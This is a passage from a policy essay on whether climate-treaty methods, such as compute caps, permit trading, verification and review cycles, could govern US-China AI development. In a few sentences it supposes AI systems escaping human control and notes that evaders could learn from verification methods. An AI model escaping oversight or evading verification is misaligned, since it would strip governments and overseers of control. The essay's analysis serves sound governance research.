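National totals are harder to establish than the size of one site. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count, based on more than 1,000 facilities, comes to over 24 gigawatts. Chinese companies also use computing power located abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts the amount available to China through foreign cloud services this year at the equivalent of 1 million H100s, about twelve times Horinger. A count by territory would assign these chips to the wrong country. Climate negotiators had a similar problem with international shipping and flights and left those emissions out of national totals, but an AI agreement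 could hardly leave out this much of the computing power it was trying to limit.

### A unit of compute is not a unit of danger

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it, and burning a tonne of coal releases about as much of it today as in 1997. Compute has no such consistent relationship to harm. The same number of operations could produce a model that forecasts the weather or one that helps people attack computer networks. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* says that inspectors can use a country's uranium stockpile and equipment to estimate how long it would need to build a bomb, but that the relationship between training compute and AI performance "is not well understood".

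Algorithmic progress makes this worse, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The pace may have changed since, especially now that AI does some of the research.

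If the eight-month figure still held, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, less than half the European threshold. At 14 months per halving, it would take about 1.7 × 10^25. A compute threshold therefore needs regular cuts to keep covering the same capabilities, and nobody knows exactly how large those cuts should be. Coal doesn't pose this problem for emissions limits, because burning a tonne of it releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide every year.

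Regulators can lower a threshold, but each cut brings in smaller data centres, which are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s. It acknowledges that nobody has established the smallest site outsiders could detect, and that active concealment needs more study. Under the worked example's assumptions, a site with 10,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^25. The higher threshold is therefore much easier to police, at least until better algorithms let developers train equally capable models below it.

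Another response is to restrict research as well. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, intended to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, would limit both the scale of training and dangerous AI research. In principle, this would limit algorithmic progress directly. But developing a research idea doesn't require a large, visible facility, so enforcement would mean monitoring what scientists work on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to do this, and warns that governments could misuse the methods and that evaders could learn from them.

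Measuring training compute also misses what happens after training. People can copy a finished model and run it on far less hardware than training needed, and developers can often get better answers by letting it work longer on each question. Inspectors who arrive after a forbidden training run has finished would have to find the model as well as the data centre, whereas Kyoto's reviewers could lose only time by arriving late.

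For these reasons, even some supporters of compute limits want them applied narrowly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests applying them only to military systems, and only if research confirms that they reduce the risk there.

### A market in compute permits

The most direct attempt to copy climate policy is Christoph's article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026), which takes as its model the carbon market the EU launched in 2005. The EU caps the total emissions of the industries it covers and issues permits up to that amount. A company that can cut emissions cheaply sells its spare permits to one that can't. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap. Christoph reports that the emissions covered have fallen by about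 47%, though some of that fall would have happened anyway as renewable power became cheaper.

Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes and cap their combined compute over some period. Developers would buy and trade permits to use that compute. An independent evaluation of each developer's safeguards would set a multiplier on the number of permits it needs. The run in the worked example would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, and for 6 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 2. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating more expensive than complying, and permit auctions would help poorer countries pay for their own auditors.

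The multiplier is the best part of the idea because it gives a developer a reason to spend money on safety. But to set it, an evaluator would have to make the same kind of subjective judgement that Christoph wants to avoid by counting compute instead of assessing capabilities, and a great deal of money would depend on the result.

Trading permits for computing power poses a more basic difficulty. Carbon trading works because it doesn't matter which factory emits a given tonne. Ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP use as much computing power as one of 10^26, but the single larger run would probably produce a more capable model than any of the ten. Permits sold to the highest bidder could also end up with the developer furthest ahead. A cap on total computing power would therefore need a separate limit on the size of any single run.

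The cap would also have to fall fast. With the compute needed for a given capability halving every eight months, regulators would need to lower the cap by about 65% a year just to hold capabilities steady. The EU took about two decades to achieve its 47% cut, even with courts that could enforce the rules on every member state.

Christoph concedes several of these limits, saying that "compute is not harm" and that permits could be only one layer of regulation. Christoph also mentions that high-stakes runs are hard to define, that developers may split up their work to stay below a threshold, and that monitoring may turn into government surveillance, but concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than none. That may well be true inside one jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States, but the United States and China have no common regulator to issue the permits.

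### What each side would have to reveal

Finding out what a data centre's chips are doing takes more than observing its cooling towers from outside, and the chips' owner may have commercial or military secrets to protect. According to War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, this problem limited the nuclear test ban of 1963. Negotiators failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection. An AI agreement could likewise start with the large data centres that each side can already see.

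Chatham House, the British think tank, doubts that the US and Chinese governments would go much further. It says China "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to the training process or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also sees no reason for the United States to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies.

Cryptography may offer a way round the secrecy. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong favours such proofs because they would reveal nothing about a model's weights. Dong doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but the article suggests that the refusal Chatham House describes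 may apply to a particular kind of access rather than to all verification. The proofs can show that a declared computation followed the rules, but not that there are no undeclared ones elsewhere, so inspectors would still need a reliable count of the chips.

Estimates differ on how soon any of this could work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and could check some agreements with existing hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker (2025) describes six layers of verification but says that checking compliance confidently will require significant progress on a list of research problems. These findings are compatible, because nobody has yet made that serious effort. Until someone does, physical inspections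 could often substitute for the missing technology, but they require the kind of access China is least likely to allow.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to check where exported chips are, who is using them and whether the use is prohibited. They suggest that the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. But American export rules apply to American technology, so these checks would reveal little about the Huawei chips at Horinger.

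The most recent joint work is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group including Chinese and Western scholars. It treats verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complementary. It says that the methods vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. Developers want that work to go faster. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

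### How good does verification have to be?

Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. Wagman thinks it is enough if cheating is likely to be noticed and has serious consequences when it is. The checks have to be better where the incentive to race is stronger, because in the earlier Stag Hunt a stronger incentive raised the confidence each side needed in the other from 60% to 90%.

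Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that it will stop. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, looks at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. When it found Iran in breach of its obligations, the pressure came from UN sanctions. The United States badly weakened the deal that followed by leaving it in 2018. After chemical weapons inspectors found Syria in violation in 2021, Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

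The United States and China could each veto UN action against themselves, so the main penalty for cheating on an agreement between them would probably be that the other side started racing again. That deters cheating only if the other side finds out early enough to catch up. Kyoto's reviewers finished checking a year's emissions a little more than two years after that year ended. At that pace, a review would finish long after the training run in the worked example, which takes three months.

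## Can a climate-style process handle fast AI progress and a disputed risk?

Kyoto's reviews were slow, and so was the wider climate process. Governments took 23 years to get from the climate convention of 1992 to the Paris Agreement, and Kyoto took effect more than seven years after it was adopted, once enough countries had ratified it. By contrast, AI models have gone from failing some very hard tests to scoring nearly perfectly on them in little more than a year.

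One of these tests is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The best model scored about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In another test, the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects and are scored on how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

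Neither test measures danger. Percentage scores can also make progress look sudden, because a model that learns to solve one hard problem often learns to solve many similar ones at once. But the contrast in speed doesn't depend on these two tests.

### What a five-year review would have missed

Epoch AI scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. If governments had signed a Paris-style agreement on AI when GPT-4 came out, its first five-year review would still be more than a year away.

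They would also have planned for too slow a pace. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The top score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. At the slower rate, AI would have reached Fable 5's level in the spring of 2029, almost three years later than it did. At the faster rate, the top score would rise by 70 points in five years, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.

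However, treaties don't have to be as slow as the climate ones. Governments agreed on Kyoto less than three years after the Berlin meeting that started the talks, and Paris took effect within a year of its adoption. Most of the delay came from ratification and from long periods when governments would not accept the proposed terms.

Governments also move faster when they already have the legal powers they need. On 2 June 2026 a US executive order asked AI companies to voluntarily submit new models for government review. Ten days later, as Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project (2026) recounts, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, which it lifted on 30 June. An AI treaty could gain some of this speed by letting a standing body change the limits without new ratification. But critics of the American review process objected that it had no written standards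 and no appeal, and a rival power would hardly accept an international body that lacked them.

### Steady progress or sudden jumps?

A capability jump, a rise much faster than the earlier trend, would be harder to plan for than fast but steady progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three, the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a single jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

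Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so they could secure their software, may be a more recent example of a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known software flaws, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Mythos's advantage at finding new flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, which may explain some of the increase. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

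Britain's AI Security Institute has had trouble keeping its estimates up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that pace. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* notes that the faster progress could be a new trend or a one-time jump.

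Steady progress already makes a five-year review obsolete, so a sudden jump equal to seven months of progress makes little difference to it. With annual reviews, the same jump would equal more than half the time between them. More frequent reviews would therefore solve most of the problem of speed but leave some exposure to jumps. Steady progress can also have sudden effects. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sees no break in the trend after accounting for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models, but he still thinks cyber abilities have crossed a frightening threshold.

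### Which mistakes can people undo?

Climate change can also cause sudden and lasting damage. One well-known estimate puts the danger point for the large polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the air already contains more than 420. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein points out in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence* that ice would keep melting and seas rising long after emissions reached net zero.

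Late action on emissions still helps, though, because warming depends on the total amount of carbon emitted. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes an IPCC range of 0.8 to 2.5°C for every trillion tonnes of carbon. The world emits about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year from fossil fuels, so ten more years at that rate would add between 0.08 and 0.25°C. That warming would be serious and long-lasting, but governments that started cutting emissions ten years late could still prevent the warming that later emissions would have caused.

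Many harms from AI may also build up gradually. The 2023 Second Thoughts blog essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* argues that each gain in capability may bring a little more spam, crime and job loss, with no particular point at which things turn disastrous. The one exception it makes is the point at which AI could escape human control, and nobody knows where that point is.

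Whether anyone can withdraw a dangerous model depends on how the developer released it. When the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, the company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and restored them later. It could do this because the models ran on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for a long time, but an open-weight model can keep spreading after its release because people can copy it.

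Withdrawing a hosted model may not help for long, either. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July 2026, scored 157 on the Epoch index, a level the best closed models had passed in March. If the same gap applied to dangerous abilities, removing a leading model would delay access to them by about four months, until people could download a comparable model. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already believe that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

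Even when a model's release can't be reversed, software owners can limit the harm by fixing the flaws it might exploit. Defenders were given access to Mythos first so that they would have time to do this. But patches would do little against an AI system that had escaped control altogether. A late agreement could therefore still reduce many of AI's harms, as late emissions cuts reduce warming, but it would be a poor way to deal with loss of control.

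### Did climate negotiators wait for the science?

Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, argues that climate negotiators acted early, while experts still disagreed. Governments held the first big environmental conference in 1972, signed the climate convention in 1992 and began work on binding limits in 1995, but strong international agreement that people were causing climate change came only around 2001. At the 1995 meeting in Berlin, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, acknowledged the differences of opinion but said that countries should not close their eyes. Perlo concludes that governments should start drafting a binding AI agreement now, so that a text is ready if the risks become concrete.

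The history supports starting talks early, but the comparison understates how strong climate science was at the time. The IPCC had published its first assessment in 1990, and there was no serious doubt that greenhouse gases trap heat. The dispute was mainly over how much warming people had caused and how much more would follow. By contrast, some AI researchers dispute that AI poses a catastrophic danger at all. The early start also led to the Kyoto limits that the United States rejected, and Perlo himself calls the Berlin talks fruitless.

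Katzenstein offers some support for Perlo, quoting the political scientist Bentley Allan on how climate scientists won governments' attention. They had not resolved large uncertainties about the size and timing of warming, but they presented it as a security problem that could end in catastrophe. AI researchers could do the same, and some have. But getting governments to discuss a problem is much easier than getting them to accept costly limits.

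The sceptics have several different reasons for doubting the catastrophic risk:

- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." LeCun has argued in interviews that language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that even a cat has, and that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that powerful inventions spread slowly because people and organisations have to adapt to them. They expect this to leave time to correct mistakes, and would rather make society resilient than try to restrict who can build advanced models.
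- Mueller's Internet Governance Project treats AI as one more part of a global digital economy, subject to costs and competition like any other industry. It also finds it incoherent that Anthropic wants an international effort to slow AI while trying to deny chips to China, whose cooperation that effort would need.

LeCun's point about planning looks weaker now that AI agents can complete a large share of freelance projects. The point about motives is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for jobs and the wider economy, where adoption takes time. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because attackers don't have to wait for cautious institutions to adopt AI. Mueller's charge of incoherence may be fair, but a danger can be real even if a company's policy on it is inconsistent.

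The International AI Safety Report, the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment, has recorded the same split. Its January 2025 edition, written by 96 experts, noted that some experts expected risks such as loss of control to be decades away, while others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. The 2026 edition has more evidence on cyberattacks. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* says the report moved from largely hypothetical dangers to real incidents, including state-level attackers using partly autonomous AI. Such incidents can settle arguments about misuse, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people could lose control of a more capable system.

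Governments could wait a very long time for agreement on the risk from AI. Katzenstein distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they can't, and finds both in climate change and AI. Air and water obey known physical laws, so the biggest unknown in climate forecasts is what people will do. AI forecasts also depend on future inventions, which are hard to predict because describing one fully in advance would come close to making it. This is a good reason to hold talks without waiting for consensus, though it leaves open which limits governments should agree on.

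### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Before testing pledge and review, Barrett and Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) describes their experiment, which put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and another €20 set aside to cover losses. Students could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

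When the students knew both the threshold and the size of the loss, eight of ten groups reached the threshold. When they knew only the threshold, and the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Groups proposed 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and contributed 77. The result was much the same when both were uncertain. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80% chance of it.

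The incentives explain why. With a known threshold of 150, a student whose nine partners each give 15 chips can avoid losing €15 by spending €6 on the remaining 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student, or €0.20 with the usual €0.05 return, but the chip may cost €1.

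*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then tested how much uncertainty a group could tolerate, using 500 students and five thresholds. The middle column of the table follows from the payoffs, assuming the group's total is within the uncertain range or one chip short of the known threshold.

| Threshold (chips) | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
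|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down where an extra chip was no longer worth its price. In theory, this happens once the range is wider than about 16 chips. The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss.

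Better information can arrive too late or be too vague to help. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played a similar game over ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed the range. Of the groups without a warning, 30% gave enough to reach the middle of the range, compared with 40% after a vague warning and 70% after a precise one. Each condition had only ten groups, so even the larger difference could be due to chance.

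For AI, these results suggest that knowing where the danger begins matters more than knowing exactly how bad it would be. Tests for dangerous abilities are the closest thing to an early warning, and they would have to be very precise. Governments can agree on a compute threshold instead, but crossing a negotiated threshold doesn't itself cause a disaster, so fear of disaster won't make countries comply. Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about climate and recommend penalties such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

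The game differs from AI development in ways that mostly make cooperation look easier than it would be. No student could gain by getting ahead of the others, and ten students shared the task equally, whereas one AI developer might cross the danger point alone. The students also knew that the loss was real, and its range of €10 to €20 is very mild uncertainty compared with the disagreement over whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

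*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms that choose how fast to advance while a known safety threshold rises steadily. Once the leader passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the risk of disaster above the threshold is low, both firms race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, they no longer both race all the time, and holding back becomes a stable strategy even without a government to enforce it.

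So a known threshold isn't enough to restrain firms that think crossing it is only slightly dangerous. The model assumes both firms agree on the size of the risk. If one of them shared LeCun's view, it would presumably race no matter how worried the other was. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest AI models for a while, as they can now.

### Limits first, conditions later

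*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes that NATO members and China cap training compute at once, before experts settle these questions. A new organisation would then work out when it was safe to raise the cap. Its conditions for doing so would have to cover AI systems escaping control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Under the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they accepted binding limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Finke reverses that order because AI moves much faster.

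The agreement would last five years. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend it for two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice instead of the year Paris requires. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre build took roughly that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

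This suits AI better than a climate treaty does, but five years is still a long time. Finke accepts that a compute cap would not stop progress, because methods and data would keep improving. At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, a developer at the cap would get about 180 times as much from the same compute by the end of the term, or about 20 times as much at the slowest rate in the range. The organisation would therefore need the power to lower the cap, but Finke's design deals only with raising it.

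The deadline also encourages stalling. A country that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke acknowledges that developers who expected a fixed term to expire could spend its final months preparing to race. The exit clause has a similar weakness, because countries can disagree about which events count as extraordinary. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

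The hardest step is getting countries to sign. Finke assumes they would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, partly because leading American and Chinese AI figures have signed a statement to that effect. But Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts about the risks and their remedies would find many contradictions and no clear majority. The proposal lets governments postpone agreement on what would make AI safe, but they would still have to agree from the start that it is dangerous enough to limit.
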